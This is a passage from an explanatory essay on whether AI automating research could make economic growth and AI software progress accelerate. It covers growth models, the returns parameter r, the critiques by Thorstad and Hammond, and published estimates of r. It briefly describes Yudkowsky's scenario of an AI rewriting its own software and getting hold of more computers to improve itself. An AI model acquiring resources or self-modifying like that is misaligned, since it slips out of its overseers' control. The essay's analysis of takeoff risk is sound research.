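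Part of that explanation is probably that the 1960s were unusual. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, that output per head in the leading economies has grown by about 2 percent a year for some 150 years. In the United States, the only major exception was the Great Depression. World output per head grew by 3 percent a year in the 1960s because countries such as Japan were catching up by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. This kind of growth is faster than growth from new inventions, but it ends when a country catches up with the leaders.

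The date 1960 is slightly misleading, because growth per head in the leading economies had stopped accelerating by about 1900. Total world output kept accelerating for another 60 years, while population growth rose and more countries industrialised.

### The broken loop

In Kremer's and Roodman's models, growth accelerates as long as more output leads to more people. Davidson argues that this stopped being true in rich countries from about 1880, when birth rates fell even though incomes were rising. More output then made people richer and better educated, but not more numerous. Models that assume population still rises with output overestimate growth in output per head in the leading economies after 1900 and growth in world output after 1960, which is roughly the timing one would expect if Davidson is right.

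Scott Alexander's essay *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) gives a popular version of the same account, based on a conversation with Paul Christiano. Machines replaced some of the missing people, since a farmer with a tractor can do the work of many farmers without one. But "tractors can't invent things", so the extra output no longer brought extra inventors.

Christiano adds that hyperbolic growth requires population to grow faster and faster, but people can only have children so fast. In Alexander's example, a population with unlimited food doubles once a generation, which is about 2.8 percent a year if a generation is 25 years. Actual population growth reached 2.1 percent in 1968, so the loop would have broken fairly soon even if parents had gone on having as many children as they could feed.

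Growth in the leading economies did not collapse when the loop broke, because the number of researchers kept rising for other reasons. In the idea production function, the steady growth rate of technology is r times the growth rate of research effort. Bloom and colleagues estimate that, for the whole American economy, r is about a third and research effort grew nearly 4 percent a year, which implies that technology grew about 1.3 percent a year. If capital keeps pace with output and earns a third of income, output per head grows one and a half times as fast as technology, or 2 percent a year. The actual rate was close to this, but that is partly because r was itself estimated from the growth of technology and research.

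### Whether rising difficulty ended the acceleration

Davidson doubts that growth stopped accelerating because ideas suddenly became much harder to find, with the loop playing little part, though he accepts that this could be true. He doubts it because, in the models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had still responded to output, even with the steep diminishing returns that economists have measured. In the same models, the fall in birth rates would have ended the acceleration even if diminishing returns had been much milder.

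If r is a third, each doubling of technology takes eight times as much research as the last, so doublings get faster only if each one makes the research force more than eight times as large. The table gives a rough estimate of how much a doubling of technology enlarges that force, assuming that a constant share of workers does research.

| Economy | Growth of research force per doubling of technology | Next doubling |
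|---|---|---|
| Population rises with output, land earns a third of income | 8-fold | Takes as long |
| Population rises with output, land earns a tenth of income | 1,024-fold | Much faster |
| Population does not respond to output | None | Takes 8 times as long |

(The second row assumes that capital also rises with output. The multiples are for the long run, after people and capital have had time to catch up.)

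Davidson's conclusion holds easily in an industrial economy, where land matters little. In a farming economy like the one Kremer models, returns to research as poor as today's would have been barely enough to keep growth steady. So if growth did accelerate in the farming era, ideas were probably easier to find then, and the increasing difficulty of finding them may have helped end the acceleration. But the last row shows that the broken loop alone would have been enough to end it.

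### Stagnation if the research force stops growing

The same theory implies slow growth in a world without advanced AI. American research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s while the population grew less than threefold, so most of the increase came from devoting a larger share of the economy to research. That share cannot rise forever, and once it levels off, research effort can grow only as fast as the population. With r at a third and population growing by 1 percent a year, technology would grow by 0.33 percent a year and output per person by 0.5 percent.

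If population then stopped growing, progress would continue but become extremely slow. Starting from growth of 1.3 percent a year, a research force of fixed size would take about 175 years to double technology and another 1,400 years to double it again. If the force shrank by 1 percent a year instead, technology would never rise more than about 71 percent above its starting level. These figures follow from Charles Jones's equation with β = 3 and λ = 1, and a smaller β would imply more progress.

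The United Nations expects population growth to slow a great deal this century, so Davidson expects economic growth to slow too, unless AI prevents it. The slowdown could take a long time, because only a small share of the world's people do research today, and countries such as India could train many more researchers after their populations level off.

Davidson is about 75 percent confident that growing population ultimately explains the steady growth of the recent past. One of his reasons is that the alternative explanations require a coincidence. In Romer's model, for example, a research force of fixed size produces steady growth only if β is exactly 0. If β is slightly above 0, growth dwindles, and if it is slightly below, output reaches infinity at a finite date. Economists call this a knife-edge condition. The economist Jakub Growiec proved that a wide class of growth models has one.

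A 2020 model by Pietro Peretto avoids the problem. When research becomes more rewarding, new firms enter and spread the research more thinly, which keeps growth steady. But Davidson points out that the number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, whereas many industries have become more concentrated. The model also implies that a law against starting new firms would send output to infinity.

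These difficulties led Davidson to put more weight on the possibility that steady growth is temporary, either a period between an era of acceleration and one of decline or a pause in a longer acceleration.

### Machines in place of population growth

Davidson imagines robots that can do any job a person can, for less money. Total labour is then the number of people plus the number of robots. A richer economy can build more robots, so output again leads to more workers, some of whom do research. This economy is like the second row of the table above, with robots in place of children, except that Christiano's biological limit doesn't apply to robots.

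He gets the same result by treating AI as a kind of capital. Suppose a company keeps buying laptops but hires nobody. The first few make its staff more productive, but eventually nobody is left to use them. If capital earns a third of income, doubling the capital in an economy raises output by only about 26 percent. If the machines could also do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines would nearly double output, and reinvestment could keep growth going without more people. Better technology would then make each round of reinvestment more productive, so growth would speed up.

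Davidson thinks this would require AI to speed up automation across a very wide range of tasks, including not just research but also producing goods and services and putting new technologies into use. In one of the models he reviews, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only for a while.

Alexander makes a similar distinction in reply to a reader who expected AI to help researchers long before replacing them. If one AI system doubles a researcher's progress, he says, giving the researcher a second system won't triple it. Hyperbolic growth requires that more money keep buying more research.

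Davidson estimated a more than 30 percent chance that such AI would arrive in time to cause explosive growth this century, and a more than one in three chance that explosive growth would follow if it did. Together these give his overall figure of more than 10 percent. Progress in AI since he published in 2021 has made the first estimate more outdated than the second. The second depends on bottlenecks in the wider economy, which better AI models do not automatically remove.

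Most economists would have chosen a much lower figure at the time. In the survey Davidson relied on, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth in output per head would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. But the survey gave them growth rates only for the twentieth century and did not mention AI, so it better reflects what they expected by default than what they thought AI could do.

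### The case that growth has passed its peak

Some skeptics of a growth explosion think the slowdown should count for more. World output has doubled about three times since 1960, while its growth rate has fallen by roughly two-fifths. In DeLong's figures, three doublings of output had always brought a clear rise in the growth rate before. For example, output doubled about three times between 600 BC and 1715, and then the industrial revolution began. The skeptics take the break in this pattern as weak evidence that the long era of rising growth is over. They also use it against Hanson's forecast of a faster growth mode, which relies on the same figures.

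There is little precedent to go on, because output doubled only about 12 or 13 times between 10,000 BC and 1960. That makes about four stretches of three doublings, and the figures for the early ones rest on guesses about population. But the same shortage of evidence weakens any forecast of another acceleration. Anyone who trusts the long record enough to extrapolate from it should take seriously the period since 1960, which is its most recent and best-measured part.

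The skeptics' other argument is that computers have not accelerated growth. Machines have been far better than people at arithmetic since the 1950s, and they have since overtaken people at many other tasks. If human thinking were the main limit on economic growth, growth should have risen as computers took over more of that thinking, but it fell. This is a fair objection to the view that each new ability of AI will raise growth. It is weaker against the broken-loop account, in which growth changes little until machines can do nearly all of a researcher's job, because until then the number of human researchers still limits progress.

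Northwestern economist Robert Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* that growth might not recover because many of the great inventions of 1870 to 1970 could happen only once. A telegraph message already travels at close to the speed of light, so no later invention can speed up communication by as much as the telegraph did. Similarly, a family that has always carried water from a well gains a great deal from its first tap and much less from a better one. Davidson cites Gordon's book as one reason to expect slower growth.

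Gordon is right that these inventions could happen only once, but the same was true of farming, and growth still rose later. His forecast also assumes that nothing of similar value remains to be invented, which the history of past inventions can't establish.

Other writers take the mathematics of the singularity as a sign of slowing. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, analysed two lists of turning points in the history of life and civilisation, one compiled by Theodore Modis and the other by the physicist Alexander Panov. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used Modis's list to argue that a singularity is near. Korotayev calculated the rate of events per year from the gaps between them. For Modis's list, the rate is about 2 divided by the number of years left until 2029, which gives one event per thousand years around AD 29 and one per century around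 1829. Panov's list gives almost the same formula, with a singularity in 2027.

Both curves fit almost perfectly, yet Korotayev sees no reason to expect a burst of progress around those dates. Von Foerster's population curve has the same shape and also points to about 2027, but population stopped following it decades ago. Korotayev dates the turning point for both population and world output to 1973. He therefore thinks the singularity date marks an inflection point, after which change slows down. He reports that Modis interprets his own list in a similar way, with the fastest change around 2000, and that Panov went on to study the slowdown of science and technology. David LePoire, whom he also quotes, attributes the slowdown to more expensive energy, limited natural resources, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics and the cost of protecting the environment.

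The close fit is much less informative than it seems. People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, so lists of turning points tend to get denser towards the present. A singularity date calculated from a list drawn up around 2000 will therefore fall soon after 2000, whatever the true pace of change. Korotayev has many criticisms of how Modis and Panov chose and dated their events, and he considers the close agreement between the dates largely a coincidence.

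His better evidence is that growth in population and output has slowed. But the broken-loop account also predicts this, so the evidence cannot show whether the slowdown is permanent. If growth follows an S-shaped curve, it would keep slowing, but if it slowed for lack of inventors, it could accelerate again once inventors became plentiful.

The two accounts therefore imply nearly the same forecast if only people do research, and the record since 1960 gives little evidence for one over the other. They differ on whether AI can do for research what population growth used to do. A skeptic could accept that it can and still expect little acceleration, because energy, materials or something else would then hold the economy back.

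### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

If AI were going to replace human labour gradually, signs of it should appear in economic data beforehand. William Nordhaus looked for these signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015; revised version published 2021). He identified the key question as how easily information technology can substitute for other inputs, such as workers.

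Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation in which the number of workers is constant and technology makes capital 10 percent more effective every year. The elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital, which measures how readily firms swap one for the other, is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above 1, firms buy so much more computing as it gets cheaper that capital receives a growing share of income.

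Growth then accelerates as capital's share of income rises, even though the pace of innovation never changes. With a fixed number of workers, the growth rate of output is roughly capital's share of income times the growth rate of effective capital. If effective capital grows by 12 percent a year, output grows by 4 percent when capital earns a third of income and by nearly 11 percent when it earns 90 percent.

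Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model. For four of them, the data trended in the opposite direction. Productivity growth should be speeding up, for example, but it has been slowing down. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a short summary of the paper, explains that capital's share of income should also be heading towards 100 percent. Wages, however, still account for more than half of income in rich countries. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity is not near, which means not before 2100, according to the summary.

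The tests are good evidence that no gradual takeover by computers was under way when he ran them. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the century, because they extend past trends, and a new kind of AI could change how easily machines replace workers. A jump like the one Hanson describes would barely show in the totals until shortly before it happened. Davidson saw the lack of signs as a reason to doubt explosive growth within about 20 years, but thought it had little bearing on later decades.

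Investment in AI has since become large enough to affect world growth. KBC reports that the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, called investment in AI infrastructure a key factor keeping world growth near 3 percent in 2026. Data centre construction adds to output in the year it happens, as building railways or houses would. For growth to accelerate as in the model Nordhaus tested, the computers in data centres would also have to replace workers on a large scale, and productivity growth would have to rise.

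## When self-improvement accelerates despite diminishing returns

If AI could do a researcher's whole job, every improvement in AI would add to the research force. Each advance might still take more research than the last, as it has in chips, crops and medicine. Progress would speed up if the research force grew faster than the research needed for each advance, and slow down if it grew more slowly.

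### Why r has to be above 1

The simplest case is a research force of fixed size. In the idea production function, technology grows at the rate δ R^λ A^(−β). If R never changes, the growth rate can rise as technology improves only if β is below 0, which means that each discovery makes the next one easier. The estimates of β for chips and for the US economy are all above 0.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of computers. A is then the efficiency of the software. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is always some constant c times A. Putting cA in place of R gives:

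growth rate of A = δ (cA)^λ A^(−β) = δ c^λ A^(λ−β)

Since δ and c are constants, the growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β. When β is above 0, this means the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. The exponent λ − β is the acceleration exponent B from the fits to long-run history, so any r above 1 gives hyperbolic growth.

The table shows three values of r, with λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes a year.

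| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 53 years |

Suppose the first doubling takes a year. At r = 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers share the work, so it takes about 0.71 times as long. Infinitely many doublings would then take only 3.4 years in total. At r = 1, the extra researchers exactly offset the extra work, and growth is exponential. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the tenth takes more than 14 years.

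All three rows have diminishing returns. With the top row's β of 0.5, a human team of fixed size would need about 75 years for the ten doublings that the AI researchers complete in 3.3 years.

How sharply progress accelerates also depends on λ. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, r is still 2, but each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the one before, and the whole series lasts 6.3 years.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

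In 2013, Yudkowsky asked much the same question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, though he didn't use this equation. An AI could reinvest its abilities by getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. He illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, though he says he doesn't mean it as evidence about AI.

The important number for a reactor is k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is above 1, it sustains itself. Yudkowsky describes three possible futures for AI in these terms:

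- In a "fizzle", k is below 1. Easy improvements run out quickly, and millions of copies of a brilliant scientist achieve only slightly more than one.
- In a "combustion", k is slightly above 1. AI gradually speeds up an economy that already grows by reinvesting its output, and no single AI contributes much of the total. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
- In an "explosion", k is far above 1. An AI rewrites its own software or gets hold of more computers, and uses what it gains to improve itself again within a short time.

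The boundary at k = 1 differs slightly from the one at r = 1. A reactor's chain reaction grows exponentially when k is slightly above 1, whereas AI software already grows exponentially at r = 1, and faster than exponentially when r is above 1.

The argument for a fizzle also assumes worse returns than any fixed value of r would give. In Yudkowsky's version, an AI that does work w gains log(w) in ability, then adds that gain to its next effort. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the successive gains are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so reinvestment adds almost nothing. In the idea production function, this logarithm corresponds to an r that keeps falling as work accumulates, so even an r that started at 2 would eventually drop below 1.

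Fermi's reactor also shows why the speed of the loop matters. With a k of 1.0006, it doubled its neutron output every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from fission products that took time to break down. Without those late neutrons, k would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, the delayed part of the loop is hardware. A better chip design adds no AI researchers until someone makes the chips, whereas better software can run on existing computers immediately.

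### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes the most developed philosophical case that self-improvement will slow down. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may reach human-level intelligence, and disputes only that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours. He considers the claim of such growth extraordinary and thinks it needs correspondingly strong evidence.

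His main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while the growth of crop yields fell by 15 percent.

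Thorstad agrees with Crawford that AI researchers would suffer less from the burden of knowledge, but he does not accept that they would escape fishing out, which he calls "a feature of problems, not agents". He argues that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

Progress can accelerate despite all of this, because the research force compounds too. Suppose AI software improves a million-fold, which is 20 doublings. With λ = 1 and a β of 0.2, the value for chips, research productivity falls 16-fold. But the same computers now run a million times as many AI researchers, so technology grows about 65,000 times as fast as at the start. With a β of 1.4, productivity falls about 270 million-fold, more than the larger research force can offset, so growth slows 256-fold. The decline compounds in both cases, so Thorstad needs to show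 that β is large, not merely above 0.

Thorstad says in a footnote that his claim is about how quickly a fixed amount of research improves AI. That makes the claim easier to defend but leaves open whether self-improvement would accelerate, since the amount of research wouldn't stay fixed.

The same reply applies to part of Thorstad's criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimization power" (the effort that goes into improving AI) divided by "recalcitrance" (the difficulty of improving it). This formula closely resembles the idea production function. Thorstad goes through Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance and finds them weak. For example, an AI that had learned from only a small database could improve by reading the whole Library of Congress, but the gain would be limited. Thorstad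 is probably right, but progress can accelerate while recalcitrance rises, as long as optimization power rises faster.

Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is harder to answer. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says a fairly small difference in design ability allowed Turing to invent the computer, while the average person invented nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was, yet unable to design a computer.

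r has to stay above 1 for the acceleration to continue. Some advocates of the singularity expect machines to become 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as people. If intelligence rose in proportion to software efficiency, which is doubtful, that would take seven to ten doublings of efficiency. An estimate of r from the past few years can't show that r will stay above 1 through that many doublings.

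Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. As further evidence, he cites Thompson and colleagues' finding that chess and Go ratings rose linearly.

Those ratings are a poor guide here because their scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in the odds. The relevant measure for self-improvement is how much research a better AI can do, which neither transistor counts nor game ratings measure.

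### Whether twice as many copies do twice the research

The condition that r must be above 1 assumes that doubling the efficiency of AI software doubles research effort. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson make this assumption in *Rebooting the singularity*, their reply to Thorstad and other critics. When Kirk-Giannini shared the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader disputed the assumption, arguing that language models need exponentially more computing for each equal gain in accuracy and that copies of one AI would share the same ideas and blind spots.

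Kirk-Giannini answered that the copies would work on many tasks in parallel rather than try to do one task more accurately. He also imagined a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented engineer. The copies would start with the same background, but they could retrain and develop new ideas. A company that hired ordinary engineers instead would have to accept weaker candidates as it ran out of strong ones. The reader agreed that a few Avas would add value in proportion to their number, but expected a company of only Avas to suffer from groupthink.

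If research effort instead rises as A to the power γ (gamma), the condition becomes γλ > β, or r above 1/γ. For example, if doubling software efficiency raises useful research by only 60 percent, γ is about 0.68 and r has to be above roughly 1.5. If better software also made each AI researcher more able, γ could be above 1 and a lower r would be enough.

The worry about groupthink is plausible, because economists have estimated λ only from human researchers, who differ from one another far more than copies of one program would. But a company could reduce the problem by using more computing to train several different models.

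Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they find much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Those safety concerns may not depend on acceleration. Suppose that once AI takes over the research, the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months. At r = 1, efficiency rises about a thousandfold in two and a half years, though each doubling still takes three months. At r = 0.7, it still rises 32-fold in that time.

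Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore models the initial speed-up separately from r. The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves when AI first takes over the research, and r determines whether the pace then rises or falls. In the simulation, computing power for experiments stays constant, and AI research labour is proportional to the level of software.

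### Feedback through hardware and the wider economy

With computers held fixed, all the extra research effort has to come from better software. But AI could also help design better chips, and it could make the economy richer, which would pay for more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include all of these effects in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, progress in one field of research raises productivity in the others, and higher output finances more research. Growth becomes "explosive" if the combined feedback outweighs diminishing returns. They call any growth faster than exponential explosive, even if it is well below 30 percent a year.

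They set β at 3.1 for technology in the whole economy, 0.2 for hardware and about 1 for software. With these values, growth becomes faster than exponential once AI does about 13 percent of tasks in every sector, or about 17 percent of tasks in software and hardware research alone.

A simplified version of the calculation, with λ = 1 and a fixed number of people, gives the same thresholds and shows why such small shares would be enough. If AI does a share f of the tasks, doubling AI labour while human labour stays the same is assumed to raise research effort by a factor of 2^f, or f doublings. Technology in that field then rises by f/β doublings. AI labour is software efficiency times hardware efficiency times spending on computers, so the number of times it doubles is the sum of the doublings in these three factors. Growth accelerates if one doubling of AI labour eventually brings about more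 than one further doubling.

| How AI labour increases AI labour | β | Doublings gained | With f = 13.4 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | 1 | f | 0.13 |
| Better hardware | 0.2 | 5f | 0.67 |
| Better general technology, which raises output | 3.1 | 0.48f | 0.06 |
| AI workers who produce output | none | f | 0.13 |
| All four together | | about 7.5f | 1.00 |

(Capital earns a third of income and grows along with output, so each doubling of general technology raises output by one and a half doublings. Spending on computers is a constant share of output.)

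The total reaches 1 when f is 1/7.5, or about 13 percent. With only software and hardware research, the total is 6f, which reaches 1 when f is about 17 percent.

Hardware contributes five of those six parts, so the low thresholds depend mostly on hardware's β of 0.2. That value comes from chip progress between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad notes that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade and that most of the others think it already has. If that β rose to 1, the threshold would be 50 percent for software and hardware research alone, or about 29 percent with automation in every sector.

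It is also hard to tell when AI has crossed such a threshold, because f measures how much the automated tasks matter to the result. An AI that writes most of a laboratory's code might account for a much smaller share of its research if choosing experiments matters more. The simplified calculation also assumes that AI labour can make up for a shortage of human labour fairly easily, but any essential tasks that only people can do will hold back the rest. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

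Just above the threshold, acceleration would be slight at first. Davidson and colleagues also simulate a much stronger case, in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. They set the model to match trends in AI progress, and it reaches a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes complete automation of software research, so the six years are not a forecast from 2026.

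In the simplified calculation, software research alone contributes 1, so each doubling of software would take as long as the last. The 5 percent automation elsewhere adds about 0.32, mostly from hardware, which makes growth accelerate. If the β for software were 1.5 instead of 1, the total would drop to about 0.99 and growth would not accelerate. The prediction of a singularity is therefore sensitive to the β for software, which economists have only begun to estimate.

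### A labour force that can be copied

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that growth can accelerate even with r as low as Bloom and colleagues' economy-wide figure of 0.32, if AI can replace workers throughout the economy. Their argument extends Davidson's point about robots in place of children. It doesn't require r to be above 1, because the economy can use its extra output to build more machines and AI workers.

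Let e be the number of times output doubles when machines and AI workers double but technology stays the same. If an exact copy of every factory, with its own workers, produced as much as the original, e would be 1. Doubling the inputs to research as well raises technology by r doublings, and output by the same amount. Altogether, doubling all inputs gives e + r doublings of output. Growth accelerates if

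e + r > 1

With r at 0.32, this holds for any e above 0.68. If e is 1, doubling all inputs multiplies output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5. The economy can then invest more than twice as much as before, so each round of growth is faster than the last.

Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could exceed 30 percent a year without any technological progress, if AI workers were cheap enough. They started from an estimate that a human brain does about 10^15 basic calculations a second. At the hardware prices of the time, they calculated, matching that would cost about $15,000 per worker. In their model, the economy would grow by more than 30 percent a year if it invested at least 20 percent of its output, roughly the share Western countries have invested in the past. Delays of a few years between paying for an investment and using it lower the growth rate only slightly.

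This second argument depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. At $50,000 per worker, the economy would have to invest 46 percent of its output. If each worker needed ten times as much computing, it would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Estimates of the brain's computing power are uncertain enough that it might need that much, though falling hardware prices would lower the cost. The argument also requires AI workers to be as productive as the average American worker, in physical jobs as well as office ones.

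Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. They warn against putting much confidence in that estimate because it comes from applying economic models to conditions economists have never observed.

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks they assume too much. He objects that models of this kind, like Romer's, depend on a knife-edge condition, in this case that doubling machines and AI workers exactly doubles output. The simplest models, which leave out research, do depend on that condition. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition is much less delicate, because any e of 0.68 or more satisfies it.

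But this wide margin comes entirely from r, and Hammond doubts that r would stay at 0.32. Without a major technological breakthrough, he expects it to fall towards zero as the number of AI researchers grows. If e is exactly 1, growth would still accelerate with any r above 0, though the acceleration would weaken as r fell. If land or other inputs that people can't copy reduce e to 0.9, growth stops accelerating once r drops to 0.1. So Hammond's objection is strongest when combined with limits on physical inputs.

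He gives Qatar as an example of what happens when labour is almost unlimited. Because the country can always bring in more migrant workers, each additional one adds little to output. The example only partly supports his case, because Erdil and Besiroglu assume the economy builds more machines and factories for its AI workers to use.

Hammond also argues that increasing returns within one business may not add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. In his example, a pizzeria reinvests its revenue in better ways of making pizza, sells more and reinvests again. Eventually people tire of pizza and buy hamburgers, and much of what the pizzeria learned doesn't help with making them. This is a reasonable criticism of treating all technology as one number, as Erdil and Besiroglu do. It is less convincing for AI research, because a more capable general-purpose AI could help make both pizza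 and hamburgers.

His remaining doubt is whether people would buy everything the economy produced. People have only so many hours a day to enjoy things, and an economy that kept building machines just to build more machines would end up with too many. Statisticians count new machines and factories as output, so measured growth could be very fast for a while even if consumption lagged. But investors would have little reason to keep paying for factories if they expected nobody to want the products.

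Hammond expects AI to speed up science and economic growth, perhaps dramatically, but he struggles to imagine growth staying at 30 percent a year, even with cheap fusion power.

### How to read a formula that reaches infinity

When r or e + r is above 1, the formulas give infinite technology or output at a definite date. They describe how growth accelerates until it reaches some limit, but not where that limit is.

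For example, take r = 2 and λ = 1, with a first doubling that takes a year. If software can become at most 16 times as efficient, it reaches that limit after about two years and seven months. If the limit is 1,000 times, it takes about three years and four months. In both cases, the formula predicts infinite efficiency after three years and five months. Raising the limit from 16 to 1,000 therefore adds only about nine months, but it makes the AI far more capable.

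A hyperbolic formula can therefore be accurate for nearly all of the period it covers and still be wrong about the end. In a Bostrom model that Thorstad describes, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. All the growth beyond a thousandfold happens in about the last three days, when researchers would hardly have time to train or test a new AI system.

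Thorstad uses von Foerster's population forecast as a warning against trusting such formulas. World population will probably level off at around 11 billion, and he calls the final effect of its rapid growth relatively modest. That is a fair description of the change since 1900, when there were already 1.6 billion people, but in Kremer's figures population grew about 750-fold between 10,000 BC and 1960. The hyperbolic formula poorly predicted where growth would end, but population still increased enormously before its growth slowed.

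For AI software, the limit could be the most efficient program that a given set of computers can run. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models the distance to such a limit, the initial speed-up and r. As software approached the limit, r would probably fall below 1 before progress stopped, so doublings would get shorter for a time and then longer.

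## How large the returns to AI software research have been

If AI took over research on its own software, progress would accelerate only if r were above 1, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubled software efficiency. Estimates of r are far from 1 for chips and for the whole economy but mostly close to 1 for AI software, so small changes in how researchers measure progress or effort can move a software estimate from one side of 1 to the other.

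### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works if both rates are steady. Researchers usually measure efficiency by how much computing is needed to reach a fixed result, such as a given test score.

Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI does this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He puts efficiency growth at 0.92 a year and effort growth at 0.86. These are continuously compounded rates, so a rate of 0.69 would mean one doubling a year. Efficiency doubles about every 9 months and effort about every 9.7 months, which gives

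r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Each doubling of research effort then makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to keep progress from slowing. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, which is consistent with progress either accelerating rapidly or petering out.

The figure for effort comes from staff numbers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, its headcount grew about 2.3-fold a year, and headcount at AI laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. The figure for efficiency is a weighted average of four estimates that differ widely.

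### The published estimates

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r for several kinds of software. For computer vision and three other fields, only the average rate of progress was known, and the paper measures effort by the number of people publishing papers. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applies a similar method to language models and computer vision, but counts papers instead of authors.

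Two more estimates come from the research group Forethought. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, Eth and Davidson compared how quickly software efficiency doubled in several fields with how quickly research inputs grew. Davidson and Houlden, in their simulation of a software intelligence explosion, based their estimate of the returns on computer vision.

| Source | Software | Measure of research effort | r | Range |
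|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | AI models on fixed tasks | Staff at AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | Research inputs | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | Research inputs | none | 1 to 4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
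| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Solvers for logic problems | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | Tests run per day | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

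(The ranges for papers and authors cover 90 percent of the probability. Tadepalli's range and the one for chess cover 95 percent.)

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the ten rows are not independent, so they are weaker evidence than ten independent estimates would be. For example, Tadepalli's average and Erdil and colleagues' estimate for vision both use the finding that the computing needed for a fixed level of image recognition performance halves every nine months.

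### Why chess gives two answers

Chess has by far the best data in the table. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has a long public record of ratings. Erdil and colleagues used these ratings to measure software efficiency, counting about 100 rating points as one doubling. They measured effort by the number of tests Stockfish's developers ran each day to check proposed changes.

Between 2013 and 2024, the program's efficiency grew 55 percent a year and the number of tests grew 23 percent. Dividing these rates gives an r of 2.4, which implies a strong acceleration. But when Erdil and colleagues fitted the idea production function to the whole record, allowing for random shocks and sudden jumps, they got an r of 0.83, which implies a slowdown.

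Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of testing does not give a reliable r here, because progress had not settled at a steady rate. If r is 0.83, testing that grows by 23 percent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year. Stockfish improved much faster than that for a time, helped by a jump in 2020, when its developers added a neural network.

Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 could have the same problem, since he also divides growth rates. It is too high if AI efficiency has been growing faster than the growth in research can sustain, and too low if progress has been speeding up. Ho and Whitfill think the evidence for a constant rate of progress is weak, and suggest that progress may have accelerated with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

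### Software compared with other industries

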